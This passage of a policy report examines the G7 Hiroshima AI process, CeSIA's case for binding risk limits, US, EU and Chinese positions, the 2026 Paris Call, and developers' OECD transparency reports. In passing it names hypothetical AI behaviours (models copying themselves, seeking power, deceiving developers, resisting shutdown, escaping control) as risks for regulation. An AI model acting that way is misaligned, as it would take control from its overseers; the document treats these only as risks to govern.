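CeSIA's best argument for legal force is competition between developers. According to its *Téléphone rouge*, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release because it had reportedly found thousands of unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. Anthropic gave access to only about twenty companies. Barely two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a model of comparable ability, so Anthropic's caution had delayed public access to such a model by only that long. A common limit would have allowed both models or blocked both, assuming that they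 were as similar as CeSIA believes and that OpenAI had no better safeguards.

CeSIA expects little from texts without legal force. After the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, it counted fifteen uses of "voluntary" in the final declaration. Its newsletter on the summit, *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, called such principles "all but designed to be sidestepped or ignored". CeSIA prefers something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets safety standards for nuclear power and sends inspectors. The Paris Call, which some governments and AI companies signed in November 2026, did not change its mind. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports CeSIA's complaint that the text has no means of enforcement, and also notes that it has no shared risk limits.

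Other critics make the same complaint about the Hiroshima process in particular. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article published on the OECD's website in September 2025, counts the Hiroshima code among the early "red lines", meaning flat prohibitions on particular uses or behaviours of AI. It adds that such efforts are often voluntary and lack clear definitions or robust enforcement. The article accompanied the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on such prohibitions by the end of 2026. The French version of the call, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, lists more than 300 prominent supporters, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. With less than a month of 2026 left, governments have reached no such agreement.

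Critics outside the field of catastrophic risk want firmer rules too. *Securing safe online spaces for minors*, a University of Sheffield article on whether the G7 has regulated generative AI effectively, contrasts the voluntary code with a demand from the head of the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that fights images of child sexual abuse. She wants governments to impose a "non-negotiable standard". CeSIA analysed 1,534 submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and found more support for binding instruments than for voluntary ones, even among companies. People who write to the UN about AI governance probably favour governing AI more than most people do, so the companies' preference is the more surprising finding.

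Defenders of the AI Act in the EU's institutions agree with CeSIA that rules need legal force, though fewer of them call for a numerical limit. Brando Benifei, who steered the law through the European Parliament, joined CeSIA and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in a letter of 9 July 2026 asking the Commission to enforce the Act diligently. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models, order corrections and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue. In September it joined the leaders of 21 countries in calling for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

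Laws can also weaken. In July 2025 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters there would be "no pause" in applying the AI Act. That autumn the Commission proposed to ease it, and CeSIA's *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* objected that developers could exempt their own systems from stricter treatment. Political support for mandatory rules is also uneven inside the G7. France held the presidency when the 21 leaders made their call but did not sign it, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later President Macron hosted the meeting that produced the voluntary Paris Call.

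A harder objection concerns proving compliance. Under the approach described in the red-lines article on the OECD's site, policymakers and experts first describe clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then use case studies to narrow the grey area between them. The developer then has to show that its system will avoid the prohibited behaviour. Self-replication is a fairly easy case, because a test can detect whether a model has copied itself. "Power-seeking" is harder to define, since an agent that requests more computing power may only be trying to finish its task.

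The paper argues that a developer of today's language models "probably" could not provide that proof, because nobody understands the models' inner workings well enough and users keep finding prompts that defeat the safeguards. Even so, it argues that the required level of safety should depend on what people need for their protection, and that developers who cannot reach it should build different kinds of systems. Nuclear regulators likewise require an operator to demonstrate a very low probability of failure, even if the operator does not yet know how to build a plant that safe.

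The argument is consistent, but it shifts the dispute from what form an agreement should take to whether frontier AI should continue on its present course. A government that accepted the nuclear rule in full would have to stop its leading companies from releasing models, and perhaps from training them. The United States would almost certainly refuse. Supporters of the Hiroshima process can fairly reply that a strict limit would not protect anyone from American models used outside Europe unless the United States agreed to it, and that a looser limit it did accept might tighten over time.

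The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, proposed a middle course before the Paris summit of February 2025. In *Policy Recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, CFG asked the governments that had signed the Seoul statement on AI safety to start with risk thresholds, which other safety-critical industries already use, and argued that these need not hold back innovation. In a companion paper, *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, it admitted that AI safety lacks the scientific and experimental record behind the thresholds in those industries, and therefore recommended interim thresholds that governments commit to revise. A provisional threshold would probably be wrong, but it would let governments begin the debate.

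### Leaving rules to each country

Vice President JD Vance set out the Trump administration's position at that Paris summit on 11 February 2025. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he told the delegates. He argued that heavy regulation could kill a young industry and that European rules on online content and privacy already burden American companies. He also warned that safety rules can protect incumbents, so when a dominant company asks for them, a government should check whether they would benefit the public or only the company. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the summit's closing statement.

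A badly designed rule would entrench the leading companies, because a company with billions in revenue can pay for audits and lawyers more easily than a new competitor can. A limit on catastrophic risk would avoid most of this harm if it applied only to frontier models, whose developers have already raised very large sums to train them. CeSIA makes a similar defence of the AI Act, whose obligations on the most capable models apply to only a handful of companies.

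Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief adviser on science and technology, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. He appealed to national sovereignty, which he takes to include the right to decide how to develop the technology. He also supported cooperation between like-minded nations. The G7 is such a group, and the Hiroshima code gives no central body control over anyone, so his position allows for the process in its present form. It is harder to reconcile with the inspectorate that CeSIA wants. Kratsios repeated his rejection of global governance at the New Delhi summit five months later, and CeSIA blames the American position for part of the summit's weak result.

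The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had been less friendly. It listed the OECD and the G7 among the bodies that had proposed AI frameworks, and complained that too many such efforts had produced burdensome regulation or vague "codes of conduct" at odds with American values. It did not name the Hiroshima code, but the description nearly fits it.

By late 2026 the administration's rules were still national but had become stricter. In June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful models, then lifted the restriction on 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare, an American legal publication, described the resulting arrangements as a licensing system in practice. The White House also launched a programme called Gold Eagle to find and repair security flaws in frontier models. In its July newsletter, CeSIA said it expected the programme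 to let officials, instead of companies, decide who gets early access to the strongest systems.

On 29 September President Trump signed an accord on AI safety with leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Le Monde Informatique's *Les géants de la tech et Trump signent un accord* describes it as a scheme to strengthen companies' checks on their own models. According to Reuters, the White House added a deadline on 3 December, when six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Washington has therefore moved from Vance's scepticism about safety rules to voluntary domestic commitments with outside checks.

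The June directive is the best argument for Washington's position, even though it alarmed the allies. The Commerce Department ended foreign access to a dangerous product within days, and national authorities like it would have to enforce any shared limit. An American official could reasonably add that the accord's auditors, if they work to a demanding standard, would do more for safety than another edition of the Hiroshima code.

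The usual reply is that AI risks cross borders. Chan, Alden and Bjola (2026) argue in *G7 France* that autonomous agents have exposed the limits of fragmented regulation. Such an agent could run a whole cyberattack, from finding the weakness to writing the malicious code, without a skilled operator. The three scholars, from the London School of Economics and Oxford, call for shared G7 standards and cross-border oversight. According to the same volume, no agreed international standard exists for testing the safety of AI agents before deployment. Each regulator could in principle write a good test, but a developer would then have to satisfy several and might launch first wherever the test is easiest. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories of the Paris Call agree that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

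The June directive also gives America's allies a reason to want common rules. Any hospital in Lyon or bank in Osaka that depended on one of the barred models lost it because of a US decision about US security. A few days later, President Macron urged the G7 democracies to regulate advanced AI together and asked Washington to share the technology. With a common limit, governments would at least know in advance which findings would lead to a model's withdrawal. Washington has less to gain from such a limit, since it can already act alone against the companies that matter most to it.

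### Bringing in China

In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, defended inviting China to the Bletchley Park summit when some of his own party objected. He said there could be "no serious strategy for AI" unless governments at least tried to engage all the leading AI powers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in February 2026. He suggested a global treaty, signed by China and backed by enforcement mechanisms, in which every builder of powerful models would agree to prevent certain outcomes. He said this was not "too utopian".

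Several proposals would involve countries outside the G7. In November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to create a worldwide safety framework within a year (Euronews, *Guterres presse les États de créer en un an un cadre mondial*, 2026). Britain wants to take international AI norms to the 2027 meeting of the G20, which includes China (Libnanews, *Sécurité internationale de l’IA*, 2026). Campaigners from Pause IA called a march in Paris from the American embassy to the Chinese one to demand a treaty (Boero, *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his AI Futures Project have written a scenario in which the United States and China alone strike a deal that delays superhuman AI from 2030 to 2040.

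The reasoning behind all of these is that a limit on Western developers would let Chinese developers take the lead. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a very large model that anyone can download, with abilities close to those of the best American systems. Moonshot published no safety evaluation. A G7 limit would not have applied to the company, and no G7 regulator could have recalled the model once people had copied it.

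How much China's absence matters depends on the kind of harm. Suppose, for illustration, that models from G7 countries cause a yearly risk of catastrophe of eight in 10,000 and Chinese models add two in 10,000. If the harm comes from accidents during development, such as a developer losing control of its own system, the two risks roughly add up. A G7 limit that removed nine-tenths of the G7 share would then cut the total from ten to 2.8 in 10,000, a large gain even if China never signed. Such limits would protect less against deliberate misuse, because someone who wants help with a weapon will look for the capable model with the weakest safeguards. Restrictions on the other models protect the public only until an unrestricted model catches up. In a race, even the gain on accidents could shrink if Chinese developers became less careful as they closed in.

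The main difficulty with waiting for China is that broad participation tends to weaken a text. China signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023 and took part in the ministerial talks in Seoul the following year. But Habuka and Socol de la Osa record that it declined to sign the Seoul statement, which dealt with identifying risk thresholds. At the Paris summit of 2025 it accepted a broad declaration on inclusive AI that contained no such thresholds. *Artificial promises or real regulation*, from the French foreign-policy institute Ifri, finds that national approaches to AI are diverging and the international community is fragmenting, and that both make universal rules much harder to achieve.

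China is also building its own institutions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, written after the meetings of 2026, reports that Beijing wants to create an alternative structure for AI governance. Its World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in Shanghai, has 29 other member countries, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, by CeSIA's count. A G7 agreement would therefore lack China's participation and face a rival organization. Supporters of the Hiroshima process can still argue that the United States and the EU need a common position before they can negotiate one with Beijing. But Chinese officials might see a text the G7 had already settled as terms they could only accept or refuse.

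### The facts in dispute

Evidence cannot settle some of these disagreements, such as how far a government may restrict a profitable industry to prevent a harm that has not yet happened, because they are about values. Four others are about facts.

1. **Is the United States still committed to the process?** Japan and the OECD rely on American acceptance of the texts. It matters which documents Washington has agreed to since January 2025, whether these mention the Hiroshima process, and whether American officials still put work into it. American companies can go on reporting to the OECD after their government has lost interest, so their reports are weaker evidence.
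2. **Do developers' reports reveal how much risk they accept?** If several leading companies already describe similar thresholds, governments could adopt something close to existing practice, and CeSIA's claim that voluntary methods cannot produce limits would lose some force. Reports that describe committees and testing methods without any stopping point would support it.
3. **How far do American and European rules agree?** What matters is whether both sides mean the same harms and would reach the same verdict on the same test results. The June directive and the AI Act's systemic-risk rules both concern very capable models, but an export control and a product rule can ask quite different questions about them.
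4. **Is China's absence fatal?** The answer depends on how far Chinese developers are behind, whether they keep releasing their strongest models for anyone to download, and whether the worst harms are more likely to come from accidents or from misuse. A lag of two years would make a G7 limit valuable even against misuse. With a lag of a few months, its main value would be against accidents.

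## Whether the United States has stayed in since January 2025

The United States has not announced that it is leaving the Hiroshima process. However, the process has no treaty to renounce, so a government that loses interest can just stop mentioning it. The best evidence of the American position is therefore the texts that G7 meetings have produced since President Trump returned to office in January 2025. Agreed declarations are stronger evidence than chair's statements. A declaration that the United States could have signed but did not is no evidence of acceptance, though it may show where its objections lie.

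### The first weeks

Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order's title included the words "safe, secure, and trustworthy", which the G7 leaders had also used in the Hiroshima texts on the day Biden signed it. The revocation ended developers' duty to report to the federal government, which had been the closest thing in American law to Action 4 of the Hiroshima code. The code was unaffected because it had never depended on any country's law.

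On 11 February, four days after the launch of the reporting framework, the United States refused to sign the closing statement of the AI summit in Paris. The refusal was weaker evidence of a general withdrawal from international work on AI risk than it seemed alongside Vice President Vance's speech there. The summit was not a G7 meeting, and the statement contained no risk thresholds for a government to reject. The British government also declined to sign, partly because it thought the text did too little on national security.

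### What Washington accepted in 2025

Five months after the revocation, the G7 leaders met at Kananaskis in Canada and issued a statement on AI for Prosperity, which the United States accepted. It mainly covered the spread of AI through the economy and the energy that data centres use. According to CADE's *G7 Leaders issue joint statement on AI for prosperity*, a summary by a civil-society project on digital policy, the leaders named the Hiroshima Friends Group among the ways to help poorer countries build their own AI capacity. The Friends Group consists of countries that have endorsed the spirit of the process. The G7 leaders therefore still mentioned Hiroshima after the change of administration, but as a form of development aid.

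The United States has a fair record of keeping the commitments it made that summer. Kirton puts American compliance with the AI, quantum and digital commitments from Kananaskis at 84 per cent, compared with an average of 91 per cent for all members. Like the G7's other compliance scores, the American score is partly due to easy commitments, such as a roadmap for getting more businesses to adopt AI.

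The ministers for industry and technology went further in Montréal on 9 December 2025. In the G7 (2025) declaration, they recognised the Hiroshima reporting framework's role in "facilitating user trust" and noted the interest in its continued uptake. They also encouraged the OECD to write guidance to help readers understand the published reports. A government that wanted the framework to fall out of use would have had little reason to agree to such a specific request.

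In the Montréal text, under the heading "Artificial Intelligence for Growth", the ministers wanted "secure, responsible and trustworthy" AI because people would then use more of it. They suggested increasing trust through "sector-specific and risk-based approaches", which suits both sides, since American regulators mostly work sector by sector and the EU's AI Act sorts systems by risk. They did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks by AI or models that escape control, although the code behind the framework includes a list of catastrophic risks.

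### The May 2026 declaration

The digital ministers' declaration of 29 May 2026 is the best evidence that the United States is still in the process. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026), lists the United States among the participants and reports that the meeting adopted the declaration. The British government's page for the declaration, *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026), records that the G7 agreed to it.

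Over six months, the American endorsement of the Hiroshima reporting framework became warmer. In Montréal the G7 ministers had only recognised the framework's role, but in the G7 (2026) declaration they "commend" the revised version. This is more telling because the same negotiations, which took months according to CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026), produced little on AI's use of energy. In the declaration the ministers merely "note" the French presidency's work on the resource efficiency of the digital sector.

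The ministers also addressed catastrophic misuse in an agreed text, recognising that malicious actors may misuse AI for cyberattacks and to develop "chemical, biological, and radiological capabilities". The 2023 list included nuclear risks too, and the ministers did not explain why they left them out. They promised a "pro-innovation approach" to the risks they listed, a phrase closer to Vance's language than to the code's.

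The May ministers also described AI differently, using the Montréal formula, "secure, responsible and trustworthy". This leaves out "safe", though the word remained in the passages on children online. The simplest explanation is that the old formula was in the title of an order Trump had revoked. But Britain had also moved away from the word, renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Even so, its page on the May declaration still gives the first topic as "AI safety", while the ministers' heading is "Promoting Secure AI".

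The difference between the two words can matter, because engineers usually use "safety" for harm a system might cause by itself and "security" for harm from people who might attack or abuse it. The May text follows this division closely. It is specific about malicious actors, but its only term for harm that starts with the system is "design flaws". A model that deceived its developers or resisted shutdown would have to count as a design flaw, which is a mild term for it. The ministers may not have intended this, and "trustworthy" could cover a good deal, but the wording is close to what an official would choose to keep loss of control off the agenda.

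| | Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Ministerial declaration, May 2026 | Chair's statement, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of AI | "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" | "Secure, responsible and trustworthy" | "Security" of frontier models, in the title |
| Misuse | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cyberattacks | Chemical, biological and radiological capabilities; cyberattacks | As in May |
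| Harm from the system itself | Models that copy themselves or train other models | "Design flaws" | Unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control |
| Limit on risk | "Substantial" and "unreasonable" risks ruled out, neither defined | None | None reported |
| American position | Accepted | Accepted | Took part in the meeting |

### Évian and the order against Anthropic

Anthropic launched two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026, six days before G7 leaders were due to meet at Évian, France. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to suspend them, citing national security. The government objected to foreigners using the models, according to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), which follows Anthropic's own account. But Bitter's *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (2026)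 reports that Anthropic shut them down worldwide without advance notice. Kirton describes the measure as an executive order signed by Trump, though the Commerce Department issued it.

The order came quickly, but it did not set a limit on risk. Officials published no threshold that others could have used to reach the same conclusion, and the danger they identified depended on the user's nationality. A limit on tolerable risk would apply to a model whoever was using it, since a terrorist with access to Mythos 5 would have been equally dangerous whatever their nationality.

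The Hiroshima process played no part in this. Action 4 of the code covers the information that developers share with governments and one another, and the G7 never wrote an equivalent for information shared between governments. The other leaders therefore arrived at Évian with a new grievance. Bitter, who works with the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group, argues that the order pushed concerns about dependence on American technology to the front of the discussions, and that the other members now intend to pursue both independence and cooperation. Von der Leyen was conciliatory. B.T. reported her as saying that the United States and the EU had to be strong partners on AI because they use each other's technology and their financial systems are connected.

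The leaders' formal answer was one paragraph in a long statement about the world economy, the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026). They asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and "potential risks" of AI, including in the financial sector. They also asked the G7's cyber expert group to improve information sharing and identify best practices for frontier models, and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk more. They did not mention the Hiroshima process, the reporting framework or the code.

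President Macron gave a more ambitious account afterwards. In the *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026), he listed nine statements that the leaders had adopted unanimously. None is mainly about AI, and the closest is a call for a safer digital space for minors. But Macron also said the leaders had agreed to build a platform on which democracies would set common standards for frontier models, with ministers to finalise the work in September. If all seven had agreed to that, it would have been the largest step since 2023. The only evidence for the agreement is the host's own description, and the paragraph Trump accepted does not include the platform.

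Bitter also cites a promising-sounding commitment from Évian to share data, carry out impartial evaluations and adopt common standards for assessing AI models and algorithmic systems. It is not in the economic statement, and of the other eight texts, the one on minors is the most likely to contain it. If so, the leaders were agreeing on how to study harm to children. Common methods for that would still be useful practice for governments that hope to test models for more severe harms.

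According to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), the leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme through which countries outside the United States could get access to the most advanced American models. This too is absent from the leaders' paragraph on AI. Bitter calls it a reported initiative for a coalition led by the United States. The scheme would determine which countries and institutions could use a dangerous model, and it could work without any agreement on what level of danger is acceptable. It could still lead towards such an agreement if Washington gave access only to partners that tested and guarded the models to a common standard. That would give the allies a practical reason to adopt American tests and the United States a reason to write them down. The most urgent reason for the scheme disappeared when the two models became available again in July.

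### The chair's statement of October 2026

The United States joined the other six members, the EU and the OECD at the ministers' follow-up meeting, held online on 20 October, a month later than Macron had announced. The French presidency then issued a chair's statement on the security of frontier AI models. Japan's communications ministry published a provisional translation the next day, and Kanehiro Akinai's article on a Japanese news site, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (2026) ("G7 digital ministers issue chair's statement on frontier AI safety"), describes the statement in detail. Five invited countries joined only for the other agenda item, the protection of minors.

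The chair's statement divides the risks of frontier models into two groups. The first is misuse, in the same fields as the May declaration. The second is cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The G7 presidency thus named loss of control as a general risk, while the 2023 code gives only the example of models that copy themselves.

The French presidency also recorded what the ministers had discussed doing about these risks. Developers could take measures to identify, assess and mitigate them at every stage, expressly including before a model reaches the market. The members needed a coordinated and converging approach to sharing information about risks and incidents. For this work, the presidency pointed to existing bodies and frameworks, including the network of government testing institutes, the international and European standards organisations,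 an OECD working party and the Hiroshima reporting framework. All of this would depend on voluntary cooperation with developers.

It is hard to judge how much of the statement the United States accepts. France may have issued it alone because the Americans refused to put loss of control into an agreed text, or because nobody tried to negotiate one. The May declaration had taken months, and the members were unlikely to begin another long negotiation for a short online meeting five months later. The statement does say that approaches within the members' jurisdictions are converging, and France would have risked antagonizing the G7's most powerful member by writing this over loud American objections. The statement is therefore weak evidence that the United States tolerates the language, but no evidence that it has adopted it.

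### A high-level group or a new organisation

The most concrete idea in the chair's statement is a dedicated high-level group on frontier AI. The G7 handles the subject through four separate channels, which the French listed in a footnote:

- the digital and technology working group;
- the cybersecurity working group, which brings together national cybersecurity agencies;
- the cyber expert group, with specialists from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities;
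- the Ise-Shima cyber group, which belongs to the foreign ministers' track.

A model that can find flaws in banking software concerns all four, and each would hear about it from different people at a different time. The new group would connect them, especially when something serious happens quickly. If it had existed on 12 June, the other governments would at least have known who to call.

The proposal is worded very cautiously. According to Akinai, the members "were able to consider" several ways of strengthening coordination, including the group. In June Macron had presented the platform of democracies as something the leaders had agreed on, but by October the ministers were only considering the group as an option.

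Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon, has talked of going further and creating a G7 organisation for AI safety. In September the Quebec news site EnBeauce ran a report headed *Le G7 travaille à mettre en place un organisme* on AI "sécurité", a French word that covers both safety and security, so negotiators using it need not choose between them. Because the G7 has no staff of its own, the obvious host would be the OECD, which already houses the Global Partnership on AI, begun by France and Canada. No one has the role of judge under the Hiroshima texts, and a permanent body could fill it by testing models and giving opinions on them. The high-level group could not, because its task would be to get officials talking to each other in a crisis.

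### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 Macron hosted about fifty politicians, company heads and researchers at the Élysée, most of them by video. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, as Stanciuc reports, but the United States did not sign the resulting Paris Call. His participation fits the Évian statement, in which the leaders had assigned the risks of frontier AI to the finance ministers. Many participants did not sign the Call, but Macron wrote afterwards that the organisers had obtained commitments "from everyone" on three priorities: independent evaluation, alerts about serious incidents, and the responsibility of developers.

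The list of endorsers also changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, and leaves the text open to new endorsements. The latest list, which Government.nl published on 10 November, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, bringing the total to nine governments. It omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI without explanation, leaving nine companies.

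According to that latest list, four of the eight parties to the Hiroshima process signed the Paris Call: Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom. Germany, Italy, the United States and the EU did not. The United States was therefore not alone in not signing, and the text cannot yet serve as common ground between it and the EU. The EU does not necessarily disagree with the text, since it has a binding law on the subject and may see little to gain from a declaration. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, so three of the largest American developers have accepted commitments that their government has not.

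The commitments go beyond anything in the Hiroshima texts. Developers promise to build mechanisms for shutting a model down, "including during training and internal use", whereas the code calls for transparency reports only from a model's public release. They acknowledge the danger of people removing a model's safeguards and promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognise that the law should make clear who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders. All the signatories see value in agreeing on how to classify incidents and in sharing news of serious ones, including those in which an AI system escapes control.

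The Paris Call lets each country decide how much risk to accept. Its signatories commit to strict compliance with rigorous safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised, so how much a developer has promised depends on its country's standards. Where a country has none, the developer has promised almost nothing. The shutdown mechanisms also cover only operations within the developer's control, which excludes models running on weights that the public has already downloaded.

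There are two versions of the text. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists "risk management and verification" among the urgent tasks, as does the Dutch version, but the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada omits "verification". Canada may have copied an earlier draft by mistake. But verification is the task that would require somebody other than the developer to check, and it is the word a reluctant signatory would most likely want removed.

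The G7 foreign ministers met in Paris on 9 and 10 November and issued a joint declaration, published as France Diplomatie's *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers Meeting in Paris* (2026). France could have worked through the G7 that week, but for the Paris Call Macron chose an open text, which companies could sign and no G7 member could block. The signatories list the Hiroshima process first among the efforts that led to it. They also list the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", the September appeal that France had not signed.

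### What has survived

The reporting framework is the part of the process that has held up best. Nineteen organisations published reports in the first round in April 2025, and by 2 October 2026 the OECD had published 31 under version 2.0, by Akinai's count. That is still well short of the fifty or more organisations that had pledged to report by the time version 2.0 launched in May. The United States accepted texts supporting the framework in both December 2025 and May 2026. The OECD runs the framework, so it does not depend on the G7 renewing it each year.

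Ministers still build on the Hiroshima process whenever they discuss AI, and Japan makes sure that they do, but leaders now mention it less. At the October meeting, Japan's communications minister, Hisayuki Fujii, called the process a common foundation for AI governance and repeated the 2023 phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The leaders mentioned the Friends Group in 2025. At Évian, when an American order had just shown how much a frontier model could matter to the other members, they turned to their finance ministers and cyber experts instead.

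The commitment to limit risk is now the weakest, and it was never strong. In 2023 the leaders endorsed a code under which some risks were "not acceptable". Neither the ministers in Montréal and Paris nor the leaders in their Évian paragraph repeated this, though no member has disowned the code. The one indirect exception came on 29 May, when the ministers commended the revised framework that the OECD had launched the day before. Its questionnaire for developers includes a question about the thresholds at which severe risks become "unreasonable". American officials thus praised a framework that includes this question, but they can fairly say that doing so does not commit them to any answer.

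Since January 2025, the agreed texts have gone no further than misuse by malicious actors. Loss of control, measures before a model reaches the market and shutdown during training appear only in the chair's statement, from a meeting Washington attended, and the Paris Call, which it did not sign. This pattern rests on very few documents, and timing may explain the form of the October statement. If the pattern holds, a first American–European agreement on tolerable risk would be more likely to succeed if it covered cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons, and left the behaviour of the models themselves for later.

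The administration may have moved further since Vance's speech than the G7 texts show. But it took its stricter measures, the June order and the September accord, at home and under its own powers, without using the Hiroshima process.

### The American presidency of 2027

The United States takes over the G7 presidency from France in January 2027, and little is known about its plans for AI. The digital ministers closed their May declaration by welcoming the American presidency and looking forward to continued cooperation, which is customary wording for the next host.

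As host, the United States could let the digital track lapse. The reporting framework would then have no agreed text supporting it that year, though the OECD could go on collecting reports. What happened in 2020, when Trump last held the G7 presidency, offers some reassurance. The United States initially resisted the Global Partnership on AI but joined that May, largely to counter China.

An early sign will be whether American officials take up the high-level group, because it requires little of them and would have been useful to their allies in June 2026. The meaning of a chair's statement will also change in 2027, when Washington will write them. A statement that named loss of control would settle a question that the documents of 2025 and 2026 leave open, though European agreement would then have to be shown separately.

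## What the published reports show about the risk developers accept

The American companies with the most capable models have kept reporting to the OECD under an administration that began by disparaging international codes of conduct. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reported in April 2025 and again in 2026. If the companies stated in their reports how much catastrophic risk they each accept, the United States and the European Union could look for a common limit in what developers already do.

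### Who has reported

Published counts of the organizations that have submitted reports differ, mostly because the OECD accepts reports all year and each count ended on a different day. The dates on the OECD's list reconcile the counts.

| Date | Organisations | Additions |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 19 | First publication |
| June 2025 | 20 | TELUS Digital |
| Late November 2025 | 24 | Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi, ABEJA |
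| End of December 2025 | 25 | Infosys |
| 2 October 2026 | 31 under version 2.0 | 16 organisations from the first round, 15 new ones |
| 19 November 2026 | 35 under version 2.0 | Four new ones |

Published counts of the reports and the organisations behind them differ. The OECD's April 2025 announcement, *A milestone in international AI transparency*, lists 19 organisations in twenty entries because the Japanese internet company Rakuten appears twice. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page kept by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, lists only 17 and leaves out two firms with fewer than ten employees. In *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the OECD counts 25 reports in the first round and writes that it analysed them in 2025, but the analysis it published that September covered 20. In all, the OECD had published 60 reports from 44 organisations by 19 November 2026.

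Japan, which founded the process, supplied nine of the 25 organisations in the first round, and the United States supplied seven. No French organisation took part. In 2026, with France holding the G7 presidency, nine of the 31 were French, ahead of seven from Japan, six from the United States and four from Canada. No British or Italian organisation has reported in either round. Encouragement from the host government seems to matter a good deal, and American turnout in 2027, when the United States is due to hold the presidency, will help test this.

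Most reporting organizations do not build frontier models. Among the first 24, Bogen and colleagues counted eight that wrote mainly as developers and six that wrote mainly as deployers. The rest mixed the two roles or took another approach. Eighteen of the 24 had at least 250 employees. The newcomers of 2026 include the advertising company Criteo and the freelance marketplace Malt. Only one newcomer, the Canadian company Cohere, is among the twelve companies with a published frontier safety policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models.

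METR's list is a fair guide to which companies should report on catastrophic risk. Six of its twelve companies have done so at least once: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere. Meta, xAI, Nvidia, the Korean company Naver, the Emirati company G42 and the American start-up Magic never have. Meta and Nvidia signed the White House accord of September 2026, so they do not object to voluntary commitments in general.

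Nine organisations from the first round had not reported again by late November 2026, and all have passed the 12 months after which the OECD may delist them. Amazon is the most important of the nine, which also include SoftBank and the Japanese developer Preferred Networks. All three had promised in May to use the new form, as had Mistral AI, Europe's best-known developer of large models, which has never filed a report. The OECD (2026) listed more than fifty organisations as having pledged, but only about twenty had reported six months later.

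Even companies that reported a second time did so after long gaps. Anthropic's first report appeared on 15 April 2025 and its second on 2 October 2026, almost 18 months later. The OECD released all 31 reports that day, although it labels 16 of them, including Anthropic's, as second-quarter reports. The change of form probably caused more of the delay than the companies did.

Because Mistral has not submitted a report, no European frontier developer has described its approach to severe risk through the Hiroshima process. Readers can therefore learn something from the reports about the risk that American companies accept, but not whether a European company would accept more or less.

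### What the OECD and outside researchers found

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (September 2025), by Perset and Fialho Esposito, reviews the first 20 reports. It describes the practices reported across the questionnaire's seven sections without grading the developers.

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the analysis, shows that organisations have no standard way of identifying risk. Some assess risks to society as a whole, and others look only at a particular application. Many use red-teaming and AI tools to search for weaknesses, and combine numerical measures with expert judgement. Larger technology firms concentrate more on systemic risks and have more advanced evaluation methods.

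The finding most relevant to risk tolerance is that organisations with highly capable models had adopted capability thresholds that trigger additional safeguards. They agree on this approach, but it allows a company to continue development indefinitely as long as it adds safeguards at each threshold.

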